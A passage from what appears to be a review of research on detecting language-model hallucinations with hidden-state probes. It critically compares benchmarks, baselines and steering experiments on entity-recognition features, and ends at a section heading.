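
The detectors' near-perfect results on HaluEval are worthless as evidence about hidden states, because the text score there is 0.98. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu reran the layer-difference probe on answers the model had written itself, the probe's AUROC dropped from 0.96 to 0.62. The drop may overstate the artefact, since a model's own mistakes can be subtler than those in a benchmark. Even so, 0.62 is a much better estimate of how well the probe would work in use.

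The text score is a rough control, however, partly because it needs the reference answer, which a detector in use doesn't have. It can show that a benchmark's false answers look different from the reference, but not that a given probe exploited this difference. A classifier trained only on the words of the answers would be closer to what a probe could pick up. If wording were all that mattered, SAPLMA should also do well on HaluEval, but it scored 0.54 there, whereas Aiersilan's linear probes scored 0.997 or 0.998 on supplied answers from the same benchmark. The two studies probably presented the answers differently, but a gap that large needs an explanation.

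INSIDE and the semantic entropy probe score low on the first four datasets for a simpler reason. As in Aiersilan's test, they respond to how much the model's own answers vary, but the labels apply to answers the model did not produce.

HaluBench offers the best evidence that probes detect more than wording. The layer-difference probe reached 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911, and both averaged 0.879 across the twelve models. Text similarity scored 0.77 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results table, although they write that it is at chance on this dataset. The probes therefore beat it by about 0.14, still well outside the margin of error. A version of the layer-difference probe given the states themselves instead of the differences between them did equally well. As in the experiments by Damirchi and colleagues, the differences between layers add little information beyond the states.

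On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA's lead over the text score is only 0.06, and the layer-difference probe's is 0.04, which fails the paper's own criterion. Variance across samples has an AUROC of 0.27, so far below the chance level of 0.5 that reversing its sign gives a decent detector, with an AUROC of 0.73. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest that models repeat common myths with little variation, so the usual assumption behind sampling methods, that wrong answers vary more than correct ones, fails.

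The table also contradicts the paper's statement that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. It lists 0.78 for variance across samples and 0.39 for a method called PRISM. But most methods, including both probes that did well on HaluBench, were near chance.

### Back to the mean shift

These results make the 0.952 reported by Lee and colleagues much harder to interpret. They used TruthfulQA and the dialogue part of HaluEval, with answers that the models had not written. In the larger comparison, the method closest to theirs, the difference of means, got perfect scores on two datasets, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu dismissed both scores as artefacts.

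Lee and colleagues checked whether answer length alone could explain the result, and it gave AUROCs of only 0.511 to 0.610. They did not report a classifier that uses the words of the answers, so it is unclear how much of the signal comes from wording. Their other evidence does not rule out wording. The mean shift appears in all three models, but models that read the same texts would all respond to the same differences in wording. Detection falls to chance with random labels, but that control tests for memorisation. It also falls to chance without δ, but this would happen whether or not the signal came from wording.

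A small pilot in Lee and colleagues' own paper is evidence against a general hallucination signal. On TruthfulQA, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers. When they applied the difference-of-means direction from those answers to 817 of the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477. The directions for the two kinds of answers were nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.095). The pilot covered only one model and one dataset, but a detector in use has to make the same move from supplied answers to the model's own. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, using two other tests of realism. Earlier findings about truthfulness partly held up, but were still hard to extend to text the model generated.

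The mean shift doesn't carry over between datasets either. Directions from different datasets had an average cosine of 0.12. A Mistral-7B probe given 500 labelled examples from the new dataset averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 when trained on that full dataset. Lee and colleagues suspect that the datasets contain different types of hallucination. They split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question topics, and the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.85. But the same people wrote the false answers in both halves, so a shared style would also produce a high cosine.

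Lee and colleagues say that their claims apply only to supplied answers. Within that setting, the practical lesson is sound, since a more complex probe did no better. The title's claim about "the hallucination signal" goes further than the data support.

### Two verdicts on RAGTruth

RAGTruth contains nearly 18,000 responses by six language models to requests that come with source material. Human annotators marked every passage that the source doesn't support. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use hidden states. Later in 2026, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski reported AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on it in *Grounding Probes*.

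Their probe reads the states of an observer, a separate model that processes the source, the question and the finished response but writes nothing. They average the observer's states over the response's tokens at one layer, reduce the average to 512 numbers, and train a logistic regression. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
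| Probed model | Llama-3.3-70B | Four observers, 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Training responses | 400 | 15,090 |
| Test responses | 100 | 2,700 |
| Depth | 60% to 85% for the layer-difference probe | 50% to 58% |
| AUROC | 0.46 to 0.47 for the two main probes | 0.879 to 0.894 |

The test set has only 100 responses, about 31 in one class and 69 in the other. At that size, the AUROC of a detector that guesses has a standard error of about 0.06, so guessing could easily produce scores from 0.38 to 0.62. A sample this small could hide a weak signal, but it could not make a detector with a true AUROC of 0.89 score near 0.5.

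The amount of training data probably explains more. The layer-difference probe has 49,164 inputs per response, so with 400 examples it can fit almost any labels. Rathmayr and colleagues saw the same problem on a smaller scale. Without the reduction to 512 numbers, and with the default penalty on large weights, their probes fitted the training responses almost perfectly but scored only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set. Their early experiments with 5,000 responses gave 0.733 to 0.803. But those scores are still far above chance, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that 250 labelled examples were nearly enough for their probes on TruthfulQA.

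Averaging hidden states over the response also helps, because an unsupported claim can occur anywhere in it. In every comparison that Rathmayr and colleagues ran, the average beat a single token's state by at least 0.070. Using only the last token could therefore hurt SAPLMA, but it can't explain why the layer-difference probe failed, because that probe also averages over the response.

A more serious question is whether the labels match the responses that were tested. RAGTruth's annotators judged responses by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three Llama-2 models, but none by Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as a dataset on which the tested model responds freely, but they mention no new annotation. If they combined new responses with the old labels, every detector would score about 0.5, however good it was. If Llama-3.3-70B instead read the original responses, their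 experiment also used an observer, and the conflict with Rathmayr and colleagues is even sharper.

Other results suggest that a mistake in the set-up is more likely than an impossible benchmark. Rathmayr and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAPLMA scored 0.803 on RAGTruth responses from a single Llama model. LettuceDetect, which reads only the text, scored 0.864 on the 2,700 test responses that Rathmayr and colleagues used for their probe.

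The headline AUROC of 0.894 that Rathmayr and colleagues report for their best probe is somewhat inflated, though, because it pools tasks and generators with very different hallucination rates. The rate ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% across tasks and from 9.3% to 55.8% across generators. If two tasks had equally many responses and rates of 20% and 60%, a detector that recognised only the task and scored every response in the second one higher would have an AUROC of 0.71. When Rathmayr and colleagues computed the AUROC within each task and averaged the results, their best probe's score fell to 0.859. Doing the same for each generator gave 0.857. Response length accounts for little of the score, since comparing only responses of similar length still gave 0.881.

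An AUROC of about 0.86 is thus a fairer summary, and it survives controls that the chance-level result can't account for. But it depends on how one benchmark was labelled. Without further training, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. The high scores on the questions are weaker evidence than they look, because HaluEval's false answers are easy to spot from their wording.

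### Reading another model's mistakes

With an observer, a probe can check responses from models whose hidden states are secret, such as GPT-4, but only if it copes with generators that were absent from its training data. Rathmayr and colleagues tested this by retraining their probe, leaving out one generator at a time. In the strictest version, which also kept every test prompt out of the training set, the AUROC fell by only 0.003 on average and changed by at most 0.018 for any one generator. All six generators date from 2023, however, and newer models may make different kinds of errors.

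Because observers can also detect hallucinations well, a high score does not by itself show that the generator had any internal sign of making something up. An observer did not write the response, so its states can't reveal whether the generator had such a sign. They reflect how well the response fits the source, as the observer processes it. To learn whether the generator's states contain more, researchers have to compare both models' states on the same responses, which Rathmayr and colleagues did not do.

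Gupta and Buscaldi tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins in Mistral-7B's answers to RAGTruth questions. They trained five kinds of classifier on Mistral's hidden states, and the same five on the states of SmolLM2, a smaller model (1.7 billion parameters) given the same answers. Because such tokens are rare, they measured the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing scores 0.005. The best classifier scored 0.242 with SmolLM2's states and 0.221 with Mistral's. SmolLM2's states gave better results with three of the five classifiers.

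With 57 such tokens in the test set and one training run per classifier, the result amounts to a tie. This is still notable because a smaller model that only read the text did about as well as the model that wrote it. Gupta and Buscaldi call the evidence preliminary.

### Other languages and subjects

A detector trained in English would be more useful if it also worked in languages with fewer labelled examples. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested this with English and Arabic. Six models answered TruthfulQA questions in English, the same questions in Arabic, and questions from HalluScore, a separate Arabic benchmark. GPT-4o judged the answers. For each answer, the researchers measured how the hidden states and attention patterns changed from layer to layer, added statistics on the token probabilities, and trained a small neural network on all these features together.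 The averages below cover the six models:

| Training data | Test data | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.67–0.83 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.75 | 0.65–0.79 |
| HalluScore | HalluScore | 0.68 | 0.57–0.80 |
| English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.63 | 0.43–0.78 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.44–0.66 |
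| Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 0.70 | 0.55–0.86 |
| HalluScore | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.68 | 0.44–0.74 |
| English TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 0.65 | 0.58–0.76 |
| HalluScore | English TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.51–0.65 |

Alansari and colleagues conclude that the signals transfer across languages and domains for most models, though transfer across languages depends heavily on the model. A detector trained on Phi-4-mini's English answers scored 0.78 on its Arabic ones, as good as a detector trained in Arabic. For SILMA, a model specialised in Arabic, transfer was below chance in both directions, at 0.43 and 0.44. They suggest that models trained on many languages represent English and Arabic in more similar ways. They also rescaled the features using the whole test set, which helped transfer between languages somewhat but isn't possible when answers arrive one at a time.

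Transfer between the two Arabic datasets looks better but is less certain, because the models got almost everything in HalluScore wrong. On that dataset, Phi-4-mini's detector had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.77% in all six training runs. A detector that calls every answer a hallucination gets exactly this score when 197 of the 206 test answers are hallucinations. The AUROC then depends on how the detector ranks just nine correct answers, so Phi-4-mini's apparent improvement from 0.57 to 0.72 when the detector was trained on TruthfulQA instead could easily be chance.

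## Whether hidden states hold more than the output shows

A probe can detect errors well and still be useless to someone who can see the model's output. The claim that models "know more than they say" means that hidden states contain something the output lacks, but papers test it with different comparisons:

| Comparison | What the probe has to beat |
|---|---|
| With the answer given | The accuracy of the model's replies |
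| With the output margin | How well the model's logits rank right answers above wrong ones |
| With everything visible from outside | The best predictor that uses the prompt, the reply, the token probabilities and repeated samples |

The model's written answer is the easiest output for a hidden-state probe to beat. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated statistics more accurately than the language model's text output did. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. But only the linear model learned from labelled examples, so part of its advantage may come from learning how large such numbers usually are. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to nearly every question in a set of short logic problems,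 yet a probe identified the right answer from its hidden states with an AUROC of up to 1.00.

Even when a probe recovers the right answer perfectly from a hidden state, the logits may contain the same information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a small example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose the right answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final hidden state is Z itself, and the logits for answers 0 and 1 are 0 and Z − 2, respectively. The second logit is always negative, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe of the hidden state recovers Z every time, but Z can also be read from the second logit, which is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1.

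In general, a model computes its logits from the final hidden state and its answer from the logits, and each step can only lose information about Z:

H(Z | final state) ≤ H(Z | logits) ≤ H(Z | answer)

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about Z. If a probe predicts Z more accurately than the model's answer does, this shows only that information about Z is lost somewhere along this chain.

Hidden states can add information beyond what is visible from outside the model only for an observer that is limited in what it can compute, such as a linear classifier, because an unlimited observer could recompute them from the prompt.

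### Right answers that a model never writes

The best-developed case for hidden knowledge is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They measure knowledge of a fact by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question and counting how often a score ranks the right one higher:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

K is the AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its hidden states gives a clearly higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

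They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these are hard to guess and have one right answer. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade the sampled answers. They then compared a linear probe with three output scores: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it.

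One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Right? | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
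| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and K is the share of pairs ranked correctly. The probability ranks three correctly (K = 0.375), P(True) ranks five (K = 0.625) and the probe ranks all eight (K = 1).

The probe had the highest average K for all twelve combinations of model and type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with 200 sampled answers per question, it was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B.

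The probe's training questions shared no people, products or other named things with the test questions. Gekhman and colleagues also trained classifiers on the words of the question and answer, or on their input embeddings. These classified 49% to 51% of answers correctly on a balanced test, compared with 64% for the probe, so the probe did not simply learn facts or telltale words from its training data.

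Most surprisingly, for 9% of questions the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. Some of these cases could be luck, since a random ranking puts the reference answer first a fifth of the time when a question has only four distinct wrong answers. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average, while choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%.

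Gekhman and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because a better internal score than their probe may exist, but a better output score may exist too, which would shrink the gap. Their definition requires the probe to beat every output score. They tried three, all untrained, while the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the three output scores together, or a prompt that shows the model two answers and asks which is right. P(True) was the best output score in every setting and is the reason Llama's gap is so small, so the size of the gap depends on how researchers question the model.

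### A threshold in the wrong place

In yes-or-no tasks, much of the apparent hidden knowledge can come from a misplaced cutoff between YES and NO. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion follows, based on the proof corpus of Zhou and colleagues, and the model answered YES to all of them. A probe on its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the output margin (the YES score minus the NO score) already reached 0.887 without any training.

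A model that must choose between the two words answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose that it produces these (invented) margins for eight valid and eight invalid conclusions:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Invalid | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

All the margins are positive, so the model always answers YES and is right half the time. Yet the valid conclusion has the higher margin in 57 of the 64 pairs, an AUROC of 0.89. If the model answered YES only when the margin exceeded 2.9, it would get 13 of the 16 conclusions right (81%), seven valid and six invalid. The average margin is 3.6 standard deviations above zero here, compared with 4.6 in the real data.

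Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The fitted threshold averaged 2.93 and raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well and requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

Giving the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 81%, while the ranking of the questions stayed largely the same. The examples seem to have mainly shifted the margins without teaching the model much about logic. Letting the model reason at length in writing raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could, so the written reasoning probably added computation.

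Villuri and colleagues also tested five models with different question wordings, answer words and option orders. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), but the margin's AUROC changed much less. A threshold fitted to one wording worked only partly for others, so anyone using this fix has to refit the threshold for each prompt. The 0.6B model already had the problem before preference training, which rewards answers that people like, so that training did not create it.

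The probe's advantage almost disappeared in larger Qwen3 models:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

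The 8B model's free replies were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither YES nor NO. Most of the difference between the probe and those replies comes from replies that did not follow the instructions, so comparing the two would overstate the model's hidden knowledge.

The probe partly detects plausible conclusions instead of valid arguments. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so that nothing could be valid or invalid, a probe on the 0.6B model still had an AUROC of 0.817. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, where the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

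### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with a probe can distinguish three cases:

| Case | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

The hidden states hold knowledge that the output margin lacks only in the concealed case. The 0.6B model's logic verdicts are mostly miscalibrated and, to a smaller extent, concealed. "Absent" means only that a linear probe found nothing, so the information could still be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

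Villuri and colleagues also found a case that the scheme leaves out. When they told the 4B model to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the margin's AUROC was 0.03 with one order of the options. The model had separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them. Reversing the sign of the margin would fix that, but no choice of threshold can.

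To rule out plausibility altogether, they built a maze task. An ant starts at (0, 0) and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", which take it to (−3, 2), and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was right, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

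Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which Villuri and colleagues count as no signal. On paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The maze results are good evidence that the method doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere. But they also complicate the paper's conclusion that hidden states hold little that the output doesn't show. That conclusion is based on the logic task, where the gaps range from 0.008 to 0.076. The gap on short mazes is larger, at about 0.12, and the maze task has the fewest shortcuts. Hidden states may therefore add most when a model has partly worked out an answer. Villuri and colleagues report the maze gap only for their smallest model, so it is unclear whether it would shrink in larger models, as the logic gap did.

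A single margin is also a poor substitute for the full set of logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran a stricter test on Pythia-1.4B, in which the model had to recall which of six tasks in the prompt belonged to a given name. They trained one classifier on the final hidden state and another on the logits of 25 candidate tasks. On the questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the hidden-state classifier was right 14.0% of the time and the logit classifier 18.1%, with no detectable difference in their average loss. This is consistent with the logits keeping what the final state holds, but both accuracies are close to the 17% expected from guessing among the six tasks, so the test could easily have missed a difference. The test also leaves out the middle layers. In a separate analysis, a probe on the best layer was about 32 percentage points more accurate than one on the final layer.

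Misplaced thresholds cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compared answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. An effect that differs between answers, such as a bias towards famous names like BMW, could still explain part of the gap.

### How much depends on the output baseline

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported that hidden states indicated the right answer much better than the models' output probabilities did. They took hidden states from around 70% depth for right and wrong answers to 50 multiple-choice questions, averaged each group, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. They then chose the option that scored highest along this direction. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method beat the models' own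 probabilities by up to 32.0 percentage points on factual questions and by 38.1 to 51.8 points on TruthfulQA.

But the output baseline was weak. It scored each option by the probability of its text as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length. This penalises right answers with unusual wording, and the options never appear together in the prompt. The direction was also derived from 50 labelled questions, while the baseline used none. A fairer baseline would give the model a list of lettered options and use its probabilities for the letters. Without one, the comparison doesn't show that the direction finds information missing from the model's output.

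The large advantage on TruthfulQA also depended on finding the direction with TruthfulQA's own questions. In the three smallest models, a direction found with school science questions gained only 4.8 to 12.9 points on TruthfulQA, compared with about 38 to 45 for TruthfulQA's own direction. The TruthfulQA direction may partly reflect how the benchmark's right answers are written. A classifier trained only on the wording of the answers could test this.

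The direction did not help when Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among answers that a model had written to TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%. They attributed this to the difference in format between these free-form answers and the short options used to find the direction.

### Adding hidden states to everything else

Li and colleagues measured how much hidden states add to all the other information available to someone monitoring a model. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open recall task, a model had to name the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions.

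They divided the outside information into five blocks:

1. The answer itself, meaning the identifiers or the chosen letter.
2. Its form, such as its length and layout.
3. Its text, which in the multiple-choice task was the chosen option.
4. Signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples.
5. The prompt.

A separate logistic regression turned each block into a score for how likely the answer was to be wrong. A second logistic regression then combined the five scores. To measure what hidden states add, they trained another logistic regression on a state from 70% depth and gave its score to the combining model as a sixth input. The gain is the resulting rise in AUROC:

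| Task and model | Five blocks | Hidden state alone | Everything | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Open recall, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Multiple choice, Llama, with its full reply | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

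Llama often explained its choice, and the last row adds this explanation to the third block. This improved the baseline but hardly changed the final score, so the hidden state's gain shrank by a third. Removing the generation signals increased the gain but lowered the final score, which shows how a weak baseline can make hidden states look more useful than they are.

The probe scored highest on open recall, but it also added the least there. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifier reached an AUROC of 0.9826, because the same identifiers can appear in the training and test data and the classifier can learn which ones exist. Li and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how well this would work for unseen identifiers.

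The two tasks look more alike when the gain from hidden states is measured as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. That share was about 14% for both models on open recall. On multiple choice, it was 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama with its full reply. The gains on open recall may therefore be tiny more because the baseline was nearly perfect than because the hidden states lacked information.

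Other experiments suggest that the information in hidden states partly overlaps with what the output shows. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. The output-based methods he tried could not recover the rest.

When models write longer answers, the visible text can be enough to predict whether they are correct. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions themselves and trained a classifier on ten simple features of the text, such as length and format. For the 4B model, the classifier predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for a probe of the hidden states. Many wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader could spot without access to the model.

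Hidden states are more likely to add to what the text shows when the model has not yet stated an answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe used the hidden states from a prompt and the first 48 tokens of a reply to predict whether the final answer would be right. On 412 replies that had not yet stated an answer, the probe scored 0.758, while a classifier using the words of the same text scored 0.641. Only 45 of these replies turned out wrong, so the advantage is uncertain (95% interval 0.032 to 0.206). Another method using the visible text did about as well as the hidden states when comparing different questions.

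Hidden states can also contain information that output confidence lacks but that doesn't help predict errors. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. Probes detected the inserted errors with AUROCs above 0.98, while none of the reported measures of output uncertainty exceeded 0.70. But the probes were near chance at predicting whether the inserted error would make the final answer wrong. The error could also be found by checking the arithmetic in the prompt. Most of the probes' success appeared after a single layer, which seems too early for the model to have checked the arithmetic, so the probes may have detected a simpler cue in the text.

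### Which version survives

Hidden states often contain more information than the model's answer, especially when the model outputs YES for every question or ignores the required format. In those cases, people with access to the logits can usually recover most of the missing information by adjusting the decision threshold or rewording the question.

The evidence supports a weaker form of the claim that hidden states hold more information than the output margin. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they hold almost no extra information about whether an argument is valid. The claim is more convincing for short mazes that a small model only partly solves, and for ranking answers about obscure spouses or record labels. Even on these tasks, a classifier trained on several output scores might close much of the gap.

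The best evidence that hidden states are worth adding to everything visible from outside the model is the gain of about 0.03 to 0.04 on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. That gain could help a monitor, but it comes from two models and one subject, and the baseline uses a simple word-based classifier on the text. A language model might extract more from the same text, leaving less for the hidden states to add.

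## Whether changing these signals changes what the model says

A monitor only needs a signal that predicts errors. To prevent or explain errors, researchers need a signal that the model uses, and they have to change the signal to show that it does. A large enough change will alter any model's answers, so researchers should check that a random change of the same size doesn't have the same effect. The intervention should also affect the behaviour in question and leave the rest of the output intact, because it could otherwise reduce false claims just by making the model unable to write sentences.

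### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the rest. Then they ran the hidden state at the last token of each name through sparse autoencoders and scored every feature:

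s = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that is active on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for unknown players. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known names. Each feature was then ranked by its lowest score across the four types of name, to find features that work for all four. The best features were in the middle layers, and in Gemma 2 2B the scores peaked around 35% of the way through the layers.

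The top "unknown" feature is active on the made-up player Wilson Brown and the film title "20 Angry Men", while the top "known" feature is active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the training data ended, the unknown feature was active 53% of the time and the known feature 6%. Familiar names also consist of more predictable tokens, but the features' activity barely correlated with the probability the model assigned to each token (0.07 at most).

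Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model and then used them to steer the chat version. Adding the direction of the unknown feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also a question about a well-known basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when they edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along this direction. Adding the known feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, where it had previously refused to answer. Overall, though, adding this feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence that these features can make a model refuse is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can make it hallucinate.

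The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Normally, later attention heads copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt. Steering with the known feature raised attention to the name, while steering with the unknown feature lowered it. Ferrando and colleagues compared each effect with that of each of ten random features added at the same layer and strength. The known feature had a significantly larger effect in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven for Llama. The unknown feature had a significantly larger effect in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all ten for Llama, but in only one for Gemma 2 9B.

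A model can recognise a name and still have the wrong fact about it. A follow-up on the EA Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, used Arabic prompts, for which the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and found that steering still worked on this wrong fact.

### Refusal as the default

Lindsey and colleagues found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replies that it can't find him. "Can't answer" features appear to be active by default in any chat, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the name is Michael Jordan, features for known names and answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball". Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made Claude name a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

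This circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed them, Claude refused to answer. This suggests a mechanism for confident errors about well-known subjects, which refusal training on obscure subjects mostly failed to prevent. This single example doesn't show how many such errors arise this way.

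Some interventions failed. For example, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. Others worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### When a large push misleads

When steering adds a large vector to the hidden state, a change in the output is weak evidence that the model uses that vector's direction, because the addition also weakens every other signal in the state. In the refusal experiment, Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state itself. If a state has length 1 and the added vector is perpendicular to it with length 2, the sum has length √5, or about 2.24. The next layer normalises the state before using it, so the original signals reach that layer at 45% of their usual strength.

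A random vector of the same length has the same dampening effect, so it is a good control for that problem. But it can't rule out that adding the steering vector triggers a mechanism that normal states never trigger. Suppose the component of the state along some direction stays between −1 and 1 in ordinary text, and a later layer produces a refusal only when it exceeds 5. Adding 10 along that direction will cause a refusal every time. Random vectors of the same length will almost never do so, because in thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to that direction. The steering experiment therefore passes its control even though the direction never causes a refusal in normal use. Patching along a badly chosen direction can mislead in a similar way.

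Steering Gemma 2 2B at increasing strengths shows how unstable the effect can be. The question was where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, and he is unknown to the model:

| Strength | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 200 | Has no access to such information |
| 400 | Couldn't find a player of that name |
| 500 | Describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 800 | Changes his name to Leo Barnhart |
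| 1,200 | Starts with a fragment of a word, then refuses |

The main experiment used strengths from 400 to 550, a range in which this example includes both a refusal and an unsupported detail.

Removing a direction is a better test than adding one of whether the model normally uses it, because removal adds nothing to the state. Small pushes are also more informative than large ones. The attention experiment used a strength of 100 in the Gemma models, which is at most about half the length of the state. Together, these results make a good case that Gemma 2 2B uses the unknown-name direction when it refuses. Steering results alone would not make that case, since Kazei got refusal openings from three quite different directions.

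### Two early methods for truthfulness

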